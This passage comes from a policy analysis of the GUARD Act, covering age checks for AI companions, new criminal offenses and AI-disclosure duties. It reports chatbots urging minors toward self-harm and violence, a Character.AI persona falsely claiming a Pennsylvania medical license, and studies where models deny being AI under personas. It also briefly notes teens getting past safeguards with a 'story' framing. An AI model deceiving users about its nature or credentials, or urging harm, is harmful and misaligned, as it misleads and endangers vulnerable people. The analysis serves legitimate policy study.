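| Yoti, bar at 25 | 1.6% | 1,600 | 9.2% | 82,800 |
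| Regula, bar at 25 | 0.3% | 300 | 12.6% | 113,400 |
| Regula, bar at 31 | 0.1% | 100 | 25.5% | 229,500 |

OpenAI's reported 12% error rate would admit 12,000 minors. The company has not published a matching rate for adults.

These results are probably too favorable for a companion service because of the ages NIST averaged over. If all 100,000 minors were 17, Regula's software would pass 2,400 of them with the bar at 25, rather than 300. NIST also gave equal weight to every adult age from 18 to 71, so a companion app whose adult users were mostly in their early twenties would send far more than 12.6% of them to a second check.

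The ID check can matter more than the face scan that precedes it. Suppose Regula's software, with the bar at 25, sends everyone it stops to an ID check. If 5% of the stopped adults have no suitable ID or refuse to show it, 5,670 adults lose access. If 1% of the stopped minors get through with a borrowed or fake ID, that adds 997 minors to the 300 who passed the face scan.

ITIF objects that many age checks are easy for young people to get around, and Ambrose lists age verification among the ineffective social media policies that lawmakers are copying for chatbots. The error rates above don't measure how easily the checks can be evaded, because they come from photographs of people who were not trying to cheat. A teenager could ask an older friend to sit in front of the camera, or use software that makes her appear to be in another country, where a company might not run the checks.

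An imperfect check could keep out most minors who are only curious. But those who try hardest to get past it may be the most attached to a companion chatbot, and they are among the teenagers the bill's sponsors most want to protect.

### Stolen IDs

EFF argues that tying access to users' real identities endangers their data as well as their privacy. One example is a breach at Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, which announced in October 2025 that hackers had stolen data through a customer support contractor. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers claimed to have more than two million such photos. The true number is uncertain, because hackers who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate and a company has a reason to report a low figure.

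Fortune (2026) reported that Discord stressed that the breach was at the contractor, 5CA, and affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. But the affected users had handed over their IDs because Discord wanted proof of their age.

The committee text would address part of this problem. A contractor that carries out age checks would have to limit the data it collects, protect it and delete it once it was no longer needed. If a support contractor like 5CA argued that it only answers complaints and doesn't carry out the checks, the chatbot company would probably have broken the law by sending it the IDs, because the bill forbids sharing age-verification data with any other entity.

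These rules could reduce the number of IDs in storage, but a breach could still happen. A company or contractor that breaks the rules could face civil penalties. The bill doesn't give people whose IDs are stolen a right to sue, although they might have a claim under state law.

Prompt deletion is probably the most effective safeguard. A break-in at a service that checks 10,000 people a day would expose about 70,000 IDs if the service deleted each one after a week, and more than 3.6 million if it kept them for a year. However, the bill would freeze every existing account on the same day, and many users would send in their IDs that week. Even with a seven-day limit, the service would briefly hold a large number of IDs. A company could avoid this by inviting users to verify their ages during the 180 days before the law took effect.

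Scanning faces first would also help. In the example with Regula's software and an age threshold of 25, almost 787,000 of the 900,000 adults wouldn't have to show an ID. They would still have to let the company scan their faces, which some people dislike just as much, but the company could delete the pictures immediately.

### Lost anonymity

People tell AI companions things about their health, marriages or sexuality that they may not have told anyone else. EFF warns that some adults will stop using these services rather than link their identity to such conversations. ITIF says the more accurate ways of checking age, such as ID checks, create risks for adults as well as for the minors the checks are meant to protect. Courts would have to decide whether that burden on adults is constitutional.

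The committee text does not require anyone to use a real name. A user could call himself "Bluebird" and prove through a contractor or a token that he is over 18, while the chatbot company records only that Bluebird is an adult. The ban on sharing would stop the contractor from selling his details, and the company would have no good reason to ask for them under the "minimally necessary" rule.

This protection depends on the company, because the bill would also let it inspect IDs itself and store the results alongside the chat logs for as long as it could justify. Users can't easily tell which approach a company uses. EFF's objection would be much weaker if the bill required companies to offer at least one method that kept users' identities separate from their conversations.

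The four methods the committee text names are tied to a user's real-world identity, but the open-ended fifth could cover a face scan that doesn't identify the user. EFF therefore overstates its case slightly when it describes the permitted methods as tied to identity. The exception would help older adults much more than younger ones, because a 50-year-old would nearly always pass the scan, while most 19-year-olds would have to prove who they were.

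### Adults without ID

EFF also points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID, no account at a major bank or no stable access to digital identity systems. Most of the methods listed in the bill would be of little use to someone without any ID, because checks through a bank, operating system or app store all depend on having one.

The substitute accepts forms of identification other than government IDs if authentic documents support them. It doesn't name any examples, but a college ID backed by a birth certificate might qualify. The fifth method could also let an adult without papers prove their age with a face scan. But a company needs to use just "1 or more" of the measures, so it could accept only driver's licenses, and an adult without one would have no right to demand an alternative.

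Young adults without ID would have the most trouble. When set to accept only people it estimated to be at least 25, Regula's software accepted only one in 25 of the 18-year-olds in NIST's photos. The rest would need to show a document, and someone who has just turned 18 may never have had a passport or a driver's license. Lowering the threshold would help them but would also admit more 17-year-olds.

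Under the bill, adults who could not prove their age could still use ordinary chatbots, so for most services the result would be less serious than being unable to vote or open a bank account. It would matter more to a lonely or disabled adult who relied on a companion chatbot every day and found the account frozen.

### Checks that companies already make

OpenAI already runs a system with several features the bill would require. If ChatGPT's model predicts that a user is under 18, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's birth date. The account stays open, and an adult can reverse the change through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Users can cover the number on the ID before photographing it.

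Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. The bill sets no deadline this firm. The birth date might be a problem under the GUARD Act, because if OpenAI ran a companion, it would have to explain why a yes or no on whether the user is an adult was not enough. It could reply that it needs the date to know when a 17-year-old becomes an adult.

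OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. Adults who don't want software to analyze their habits can therefore stop the predictions, but only by showing Persona their face or an identity document.

Mistaking an adult for a teenager also has milder consequences under OpenAI's system than it would under the bill. The adult can still use ChatGPT with extra restrictions, whereas an adult who failed an AI companion's age check under the bill would be shut out until they provided better proof. Companies can tolerate more of these mistakes when adults only face extra restrictions.

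*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the teenage version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. Those limits make it less likely to count as an AI companion. But if the adult version counted as one, sorting users by predicted age would not satisfy the committee text, and OpenAI would have to obtain proof of age from every adult who used it.

Identifying a teenager correctly also does little good if the protections then fail. Common Sense Media's October criticism of ChatGPT for Teens drew on more than 4,000 prompts that its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tried before and after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play. But none of the more than a dozen parent-linked test accounts produced an alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal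 thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

Discord has tried outside age checks again since its breach. It told Fortune that only a small number of users took part in the test and that the information they submitted could be stored for up to seven days before deletion. OpenAI and Discord have both used a one-week limit without a federal law requiring it, which suggests that Congress could write a similar deadline into the bill without making the checks unworkable.

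## The new criminal offenses: sexual content and self-harm

Section 4 of the committee text would create two federal crimes that apply to every AI chatbot, including general-purpose assistants that wouldn't have to check anyone's age. It would be a crime for a company to offer the public a chatbot that it knows engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, and a separate crime to offer one that it knows urges minors toward suicide, self-injury or violence. A prosecutor could prove either knowledge or reckless disregard, which roughly means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The penalty would be a fine, with no prison term.

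Both crimes would go into a new section 91 of title 18 of the US Code, the title that contains most federal crimes.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) lists a prohibited act, a mental state and a basis for federal jurisdiction among the core components of a federal crime. In section 91, the act is to "make publicly available an artificial intelligence chatbot." The prosecutor would also have to prove that the chatbot treats minors in one of the ways the section lists, and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it. Similarly, under a law against selling toys that the seller knows contain lead, the act would be the sale, and the prosecutor would also have to prove that the toy contained lead and that the seller knew it.

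The prosecutor would need evidence about real minors, so a chatbot's sexual conversation with an adult researcher posing as a 13-year-old would not be enough. Evidence about a single minor might suffice, even though most of the wording is plural, because plural words in federal statutes generally include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. Published tests with fictional children could still help prove what a company knew.

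Section 91 doesn't mention interstate commerce, the usual basis for federal jurisdiction, although some older laws on obscene images do. A defendant could object to the omission, but it probably wouldn't matter much, because a chatbot that people across the country use over the internet is clearly part of interstate commerce.

### How the committee rewrote the offenses

| | Introduced text | Committee text |
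|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | To "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot | To "make publicly available" a chatbot |
| Sexual offense | The chatbot "poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to create or send images of it | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct, erotically describes or simulates it to them, or gives them certain sexual material |
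| Self-harm and violence offense | The chatbot "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age | The chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent unlawful violence or homicide |
| Maximum stated fine | $100,000 per offense | $250,000 per offense |

The most important change is that the committee text removes "poses a risk" and applies only if the chatbot actually engages in the prohibited behavior. Almost any chatbot poses some risk of a sexual reply, so under the earlier wording, a developer who knew that might have broken the law before the chatbot had said anything to a child.

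The committee also removed "design" and "develop." If one company built a language model and licensed it to another that ran a chatbot app, the introduced text could have applied to both. Under the committee text, the app's operator is the obvious defendant, and the model's maker would be liable only if a court decided that it had also made the chatbot publicly available.

The sexual offense in the committee text is broader than the one in the introduced text in that it covers what the chatbot itself describes. The introduced text covered what a chatbot tried to get a minor to do, so it might not have applied to a chatbot that wrote an erotic scene for a 14-year-old and asked for nothing in return. But the introduced text expressly covered a chatbot that asked a child for sexual pictures. The committee text doesn't list that, though a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot that persuades a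 child to pose for such a picture "engages" the child in sexually explicit conduct.

Several summaries mix the two versions. After the vote, K-12 Dive reported a maximum criminal fine of $100,000 and described the second offense as encouraging or promoting violence. Both details come from the introduced text. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* gives the new $250,000 figure but uses the old wording, "promote or coerce". Senator Josh Hawley's office described the committee text more accurately, as penalizing companies whose chatbots "solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence."

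### What counts as sexual content

The committee text uses the definition of "sexually explicit conduct" in section 2256(2)(A) of the U.S. Code's chapter 110, which covers the sexual exploitation of children. The definition lists actual or simulated intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. It does not include flirting, kissing or declarations of love. Much of the "romantic or sensual" conversation that Meta's internal rules once allowed with children would therefore not be a crime under section 91, although the companion ban might prevent it.

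The offense covers a description of intercourse only if the chatbot "erotically describes" it, which should exclude sex education and most medical advice. For example, a chatbot should still be able to explain to a 15-year-old how pregnancy happens. The bill doesn't define "erotically", so it is less clear whether a chatbot could retell a sex scene from a novel on a school reading list.

The offense also covers "obscene material." In American law, obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material that, among other things, is patently offensive and lacks serious value.

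The committee's separate clause on images is awkwardly worded. It applies to material that "erotically depicts" a "visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct, which literally means a picture of a picture. The sponsors presumably meant the picture itself, and a court might read the clause that way. But courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, so the sponsors would be wise to fix the wording before a floor vote.

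The image clause also refers to section 1466A(a), from the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. That law covers drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images, even if the child depicted does not exist, so it could cover images that a chatbot generates. In a March petition to the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), a man convicted over a hand-drawn cartoon argued that applying the law to such drawings violates the First Amendment.

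### What counts as urging self-harm or violence

Soliciting someone means asking or urging them to do something, whether or not they do it. A prosecutor who showed that a chatbot solicited a minor's suicide would therefore not have to prove that the minor died or that the chatbot caused the death. The families suing Character.AI and OpenAI for wrongful death have a much harder task because they must prove causation.

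The verbs also don't cover some of what those families describe. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Juliana Peralta told a Character.AI chatbot that she was going to write a suicide letter, and it neither discouraged her nor directed her to emergency services or her parents. Failing to help her was dangerous, but it is not soliciting, inducing or coercing. A chatbot that romanticizes death in general terms might have "promoted" suicide under the introduced text, but under the committee text a prosecutor would have to show that it urged or persuaded minors to act.

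Jane Doe testified that a chatbot told her son that killing his parents would be an understandable response to screen-time limits. A jury might interpret that as an invitation or only as approval. Timing would matter less than it would for lesser violence, because "imminent" applies to "physical or sexual violence" but apparently not to "homicide," which the committee added at the end of the list.

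### Reckless disregard when the output varies

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* (the Latin legal term for a guilty mind), a reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and disregards it, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, a customer at a rooftop bar is negligent when he leaves a glass on the ledge without realizing that it could fall on someone. If he had realized the danger and left the glass there anyway, he would have been reckless.

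The bill does not define "reckless" or "disregard", so courts would have to rely on earlier cases, which may not provide a clear definition. NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, has called recklessness an inherently "weak" requirement and found that federal courts do not interpret it consistently.

A chatbot can give a safe reply to a message one time and a harmful reply to the same message the next, so it isn't clear when it becomes a "fact" that the chatbot "engages" minors in sexual conduct. One conversation could be enough, or the present tense could imply repeated conduct.

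The number of users matters too. Suppose a chatbot urges self-injury in one of every million conversations with minors. A service that holds five million such conversations a day should expect about five of these replies each day. A hobbyist's chatbot that holds 1,000 a month has only about a 1% chance of producing one in a year. A large company that knows its failure rate therefore knows, for practical purposes, that its chatbot is urging some minors to hurt themselves. Whether a court would call this risk "substantial" could depend on whether it looked at each conversation or the whole service.

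Four situations show how the standard might work.

Suppose testers run 100,000 simulated conversations before a chatbot's release, and it urges a fictional teenager toward self-injury in three of them. If the company changes the model, repeats the tests and finds no more failures, it was aware of the risk but didn't disregard it. A conviction would be unlikely, even if a real teenager later received such a reply. If the company instead releases the chatbot unchanged on the large service in the previous example, it should expect about 150 such replies a day, and the test results would be strong evidence of recklessness.

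Clean tests don't prove that a chatbot is safe. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about three in 10,000. At five million conversations a day, that would allow up to about 1,500 failures a day. But the law would not require certainty, and a company that had tested seriously and found no failures would have a good defense.

The easiest case for a prosecutor is a company that knows about a recurring problem and doesn't fix it. If parents complain for months that a character is having sexual conversations with their 13-year-olds, and the company's own logs confirm it, the company probably has actual knowledge. Having made the chatbot available before learning of the problem probably wouldn't be a defense, because a company that keeps a chatbot online is still making it available. The bill doesn't say how quickly the company would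 have to act.

A third possibility is that a 16-year-old defeats the safeguards, for example by telling the chatbot that everything is for a story. Section 91 has no exception for this. If she invented the trick herself, the company had no reason to know about it. If the trick had been circulating on forums since spring, and the company had seen it and done nothing, the case would look more like the unfixed pattern. For the self-harm offense, the defense could also argue that a chatbot that writes a speech because the user demanded it has not clearly solicited or induced her to do anything.

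Finally, a 15-year-old might claim to be an adult. The offense concerns minors, so the company would have to know, or recklessly disregard, that its chatbot was having these conversations with people under 18. One convincing lie would probably not make the company reckless. But any company that offers erotic chat to anyone who types in an adult birth date knows that some teenagers lie about their age. A company would have more trouble claiming it was unaware of the risk if it launched an erotic mode after learning from internal figures that its software mistook 12% of minors for adults, the rate reported for OpenAI's system.

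### Why companies might check ages anyway

Under the committee text, only AI companions need age checks, but the criminal offenses, mainly the sexual one, give other chatbot companies a reason to learn which users are minors. A company won't lose customers by barring its chatbot from encouraging suicide, so it can apply that rule to every user without knowing their ages. But many adults want erotic fiction and may lawfully read it, while sending it to a 15-year-old could be a crime.

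A company that runs an ordinary writing assistant could block erotica for everyone, but it would lose some adult customers. It could check the ages of only those users who ask for erotica. Or it could predict users' ages from their behavior and restrict those who seem young. Checking only the users who ask for erotica would mean asking far fewer people for ID than the bill as introduced would have required, but it would also create an especially sensitive record of who had asked for sexual content.

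For a general assistant, any of these would usually cost less than blocking young users altogether, the reaction that EFF predicts.

Learning users' ages also carries a legal risk. If a company's software has labeled an account as probably belonging to a 14-year-old, the company can no longer claim it had no idea the user was a minor. Some lawyers might therefore advise a company not to ask users' ages. That would be risky, because a jury could treat deliberately not finding out as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

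### Fines without prison

Congress grades federal crimes by the longest prison term they allow. A crime with no prison term is an "infraction", the lowest grade (Berris and Bush, 2025, *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*). By default, an organization that commits an infraction can be fined up to $10,000. Section 91 sets a higher maximum, which would replace that default.

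A court can impose a fine above $250,000, although most summaries treat that figure as the maximum. Under the U.S. Code's general rules on fines, the limit can rise to twice what the defendant gained from a crime or twice what other people lost by it. A lower limit in a particular law overrides this rule only if that law expressly says so, and section 91 doesn't. If a company earned $2 million from an offense, for example through an erotic chatbot that it knew was popular with minors, the maximum fine could be $4 million. Prosecutors would have to show how much of the revenue came from the offense, and a court may decline to apply the rule if the calculation would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

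The meaning of "per offense" is also unclear. Suppose a chatbot has sexual conversations with 40 minors. If each minor counts as a separate offense, the stated fines could total $10 million. If the offense is making one chatbot available, the total is $250,000. The second reading fits the wording better, because the prohibited act is offering the chatbot, not each conversation.

A judge setting the fine would have to consider the company's size and resources, other people's losses, and whatever the company had done to discipline those responsible and prevent a repeat. Safety work could therefore reduce a fine even if it didn't prevent a conviction.

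### Section 230 and federal crimes

Internet companies often defend themselves with Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a forum, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum.

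Lawyers disagree about how this applies to chatbots, which generate their own replies. A service loses the protection for content it helped create, and a chatbot company arguably helps create its chatbot's replies. Character.AI could have responded that its users wrote many of the characters' personalities.

A court would not need to settle that dispute in a prosecution under section 91. Section 230's exception for federal criminal law lists several statutes and then adds "any other Federal criminal statute." The new offenses would fall under it without any mention of Section 230 in the bill. The exception doesn't cover state criminal laws, so a company might raise a Section 230 defense against a state prosecutor that wouldn't be available in a federal prosecution for these offenses.

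### Whether the offenses are too weak

For the largest companies, the stated fines fall short of the "tough enforcement with criminal and civil penalties" that Blumenthal promised in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, from Senator Hawley's office. Meta's $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media equals 72,000 fines of $250,000. No executive would risk prison under section 91, even if the evidence clearly showed that they knew what the chatbot was doing.

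A conviction could still hurt a company more than the fine would, by damaging its reputation and giving families useful evidence for their own lawsuits. For small developers, the fine would also be significant. But prosecutors have limited time and would have to prove a company's state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt, for what might be a modest fine. They may prefer to pursue civil penalties for breaking the companion rules, where those apply. The criminal offenses would matter most for general-purpose chatbots, which the companion ban doesn't cover.

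The sexual offense also protects only minors who use chatbots, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that plays a child in a sexual conversation with an adult. A draft bill that Senator Husted's office (2026) published in June would outlaw chatbots "designed to simulate" a minor in such conversations, if the content is obscene and would also break another criminal law. Because that offense depends on design, it would not cover a general assistant that played a minor by accident.

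### Whether they are too broad

*The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, a briefing from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes the main case that the offenses go too far. It argues that developers can't fully predict what their systems will write, and that a vague recklessness standard would push them to restrict speech too much or leave the market. It also objects that the bill punishes "the possibility of harm, not the harm itself."

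That last objection was a fair criticism of the bill as introduced, the version the Reason Foundation describes. The committee answered it by deleting "poses a risk." A week before the vote, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, similarly told the committee that the bill penalized a product's expressiveness, "not any actual unlawful activity." But NetChoice was referring to the rules on tone and emotional connection, so its complaint applies better to the bill's definition of a companion than to either criminal offense.

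A developer who could not have known about a failure was not reckless, which weakens the objection that a chatbot's output is unpredictable. The more serious problem is that section 91 has no safe harbor, a rule that would protect companies that take certain precautions. The Reason Foundation wants one for developers who take reasonable safety measures, document their tests and respond to the risks they find.

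Without such a rule, the offenses could discourage testing, because a company that tests for dangerous replies creates a written record of every one it finds. If it never tests, it may only be negligent, which is not a crime under section 91. A prosecutor could argue that skipping tests was reckless, particularly after so much publicity about teenagers' deaths, but a company that tested would still have produced more evidence against itself.

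A 1998 federal law on websites with material harmful to minors gave a defense to anyone who had in good faith restricted minors' access with a credit card check, an adult access code or another reasonable measure. Courts blocked that law on free-speech grounds, but its defense could still serve as a model for section 91, which gives a company no guaranteed protection even if it has checked every user's ID.

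### Whether they duplicate existing crimes

Federal law already punishes much of the worst sexual material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Obscenity* lists about ten offenses, including section 1466A. A company that knowingly distributed the images described in that section could already face a felony charge, and a person convicted of it faces at least five years in prison. Section 2251, the U.S. Code's *Sexual exploitation of children* law, covers anyone who persuades a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct in order to produce images of it. For these images, section 91 would mainly add a lesser charge that is easier to prove because it requires only recklessness.

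The overlap is much smaller for text. Supporters of the bill often argue that the same messages would be criminal if a person had sent them. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* makes this point about the chatbot that urged Sewell Setzer to "come home." That claim is too strong for this message, since a prosecutor would have to prove what a human sender meant by it. But people have gone to jail for urging others to kill themselves. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to end his life.

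Existing crimes of this kind depend on what the person sending the message intended or knew. A chatbot's reply has no human sender, and the company's staff may never have seen it. Section 91 avoids this problem by basing liability on what the company knew about its product in general. No existing federal crime does that for chatbots that urge minors toward suicide, so the self-harm offense is harder to dismiss as redundant than the sexual content offense.

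## The duty to say that a chatbot is not human and not a licensed professional

Like the criminal offenses, the disclosure duties in section 5(c) of the committee text cover every public AI chatbot, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. But they protect adults as well as minors, so a company could comply without knowing a user's age. Some opponents of age checks favor such measures. Ambrose, for example, recommends that lawmakers focus on transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents.

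### The four duties and what the committee changed

A company's chatbot would have to identify itself as an AI, confirm this when a user asks, never claim a professional license, and tell users that it doesn't provide professional services. The committee significantly changed only the first of these duties from the introduced text.

| Duty | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is "an artificial intelligence system and not a human being" | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
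| Not "claim to be a human being or otherwise respond deceptively" when a user asks if it is human | Required | Required |
| Not represent, "directly or indirectly", that it is a licensed professional | Required | Required |
| Disclose that it provides no "medical, legal, financial, or psychological services" and that users should consult a licensed professional | At the start and "at reasonably regular intervals" | At the start and "at reasonably regular intervals" |

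Suppose an adult talks to a romantic companion chatbot for three hours. The introduced text would have required the chatbot to disclose at the start that it isn't human and to repeat this at least five times. The committee text requires this disclosure only at the start, though the chatbot would still have to say from time to time that it doesn't provide legal or financial services. Those statements might also remind the user that it is a machine, but the bill doesn't require them to.

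The change moves the bill away from the frequent reminders that the psychologist Mitch Prinstein requested at the Senate hearing.

Some summaries don't reflect the change. PolicyRisk gives the committee text's $250,000 fines but still describes a reminder about every 30 minutes. The Record made a different mistake. It first reported that the disclosure duties applied to companions, then corrected its story to say that they apply to AI chatbots.

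The bill doesn't define "conversation", so a company might treat either each new chat window or each return after a break as a new one. It doesn't define "clearly and conspicuously" either. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a screenshot of Character.AI's label "This is A.I." and notes its small type. The paper suggests that such labels may keep users immersed while technically satisfying transparency rules. A court could decide that such a label is not conspicuous enough.

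The duties are also strict. Section 5(c), unlike the sections creating the criminal offenses, doesn't mention the company's state of mind. If a chatbot claimed just once to be a licensed lawyer, the company would seem to have broken the law even if it had tried to prevent such claims. The rule about claiming to be human is slightly less strict, because it requires the company to program the chatbot in a certain way. But the programming must "ensure" the result, which is hard to do with software whose answers vary.

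### Applying the duties to four chatbots

After the opening notice, a chatbot playing a detective in 1920s Chicago can probably talk about his childhood and his bad knee. The phrase "when asked by a user" seems to apply both to claims to be human and to other deceptive answers, because "otherwise" implies that such a claim is one kind of deceptive answer. On that reading, the chatbot could stay in character until the user asked whether it was human.

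It may be unclear whether a user is really asking if the chatbot is human. If a user's character asks a chatbot playing a detective, "Are you a man or a ghost?", the user probably isn't asking about the software. Gausen and colleagues argue that a chatbot should always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but can say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that question is about a role. The bill doesn't make this distinction, and it doesn't let users waive the rule by telling a chatbot never to break character.

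The ban on claiming a license is harder to reconcile with fiction because it applies even if nobody asks. In a hospital drama, a character might introduce herself as a surgeon. A company could argue that the line describes the character and not the chatbot, but the bill has no exception for fiction, and the word "indirectly" weakens that argument.

The required notice could be false for a licensed clinic's own chatbot. For example, a clinic might put a general-purpose chatbot on its public website, where it asks about symptoms and a doctor reviews its recommendations. That looks like a medical service, but the chatbot would have to tell patients that it doesn't provide medical services. The bill has no exception for chatbots that licensed professionals supervise, though the duties might not apply to a chatbot that only the clinic's patients can use, or to one that can only book appointments.

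Voice assistants that compose their own answers are AI chatbots too, and a voice-only device would have to speak its notices aloud. A short version might be, "I'm an AI system, not a human being. I don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. For such advice, please consult a licensed professional." Those 25 words take about ten seconds to say at an ordinary pace. Someone who asked 20 separate questions a day would hear more than three minutes of notices if each question counted as a new conversation. They would hear far less if a company could treat a whole day's use as one conversation.

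A general assistant could still answer medical questions, because the bill restricts what a chatbot claims to be, not the subjects it discusses. However, it would have to state that it doesn't provide medical services even when it explains a blood test in detail. A company could defend that statement by distinguishing information from treatment, but the instruction that follows, to consult a professional "for such advice," blurs the distinction.

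The notice could help when a chatbot gives wrong advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A notice might have sent him to a doctor sooner. But the same notice would also appear when someone asks for a soup recipe, and people tend to stop reading messages that are usually irrelevant.

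### Chatbots that claimed to be doctors

Megan Garcia said Character.AI's chatbots posed as licensed professionals with her son. The best-documented case of a chatbot doing this comes from an investigation by Pennsylvania. On May 1, 2026, the day after the committee vote, the state sued Character.AI's owner for practicing medicine without a license.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had attended medical school in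 London and held a Pennsylvania license, and it gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. It had already created a 12-member task force and a system for reporting chatbots that may be practicing a profession without a license. The suit appears to be unresolved. The company's bankruptcy probably won't stop it, because states can generally keep enforcing health and safety laws against a bankrupt company.

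*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. The reporter either chose a ready-made character or wrote a description to create a doctor, then asked about symptoms. The test shows that these services failed to block false claims, but not how often they mislead patients.

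Pennsylvania has to apply a law written for people to the chatbot's behavior. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) identifies the broader issue as whether an AI character's role-play can become conduct that the state regulates as medicine. The GUARD Act would make such a case simpler, because the government would have to show only that the chatbot had claimed to be a licensed professional, not that it had practiced medicine.

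Several states have gone further than the GUARD Act, which would not prevent an adult from using a chatbot for something like therapy as long as the chatbot didn't claim to be a licensed therapist. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Rules against misrepresenting licensed services are also common in the 12 state laws that Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

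### How reliably chatbots admit to being AI

A company can easily display a notice when a chat opens. It is harder to control what the chatbot says an hour later.

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked six AI models 20 versions of the question "Are you human?" They varied the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. With an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman named Jane, cut that rate to below 50% in most of the models. When the prompt instructed the models not to say they were AI, they disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

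The researchers then added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked," but the rate stayed below 25% when prompts also told the models to hide their identity. Companies would probably need stronger measures, such as training a model to always be honest about its identity, or adding a filter that detects the question and blocks evasive answers. The study tested older models in short English exchanges, so current products may do better.

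False professional histories are also common. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 openly available models by telling them to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician, then asking about their expertise. Across these roles, the models acknowledged being AIs in only 36.2% of answers, compared with more than 99% when they had no such role. Models acting as neurosurgeons acknowledged it only 3.8% of the time when asked how they had acquired their knowledge. Some models described medical school and surgical residencies, which could easily count as an indirect claim to be a licensed physician.

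Diep's prompts assigned these human careers, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant invents one. They do show that a prompt's wording affects disclosure. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised the overall disclosure rate for that role from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A company could therefore reduce violations by adding one sentence to a prompt, but a third of the answers still failed to mention AI, and the bill makes no allowance for a failure rate.

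### Whether disclosures change attachment, trust or behavior

A notice can correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but most people who become attached to companion chatbots don't seem to believe that. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that Replika users knew the chatbot was artificial, yet most described an emotional connection similar to or stronger than those they had with people. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users' conversations with AI mattered to them emotionally even though they knew it was artificial.

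Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, therefore doubt that reminders will prevent attachment. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that reminders could increase it. Many people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer.

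The two researchers also warn that reminders could hurt isolated users. Someone who feels that only a chatbot understands them may feel lonelier when reminded that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, a user might come to see death as a way of joining the chatbot. Campos-Castillo notes that a young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message.

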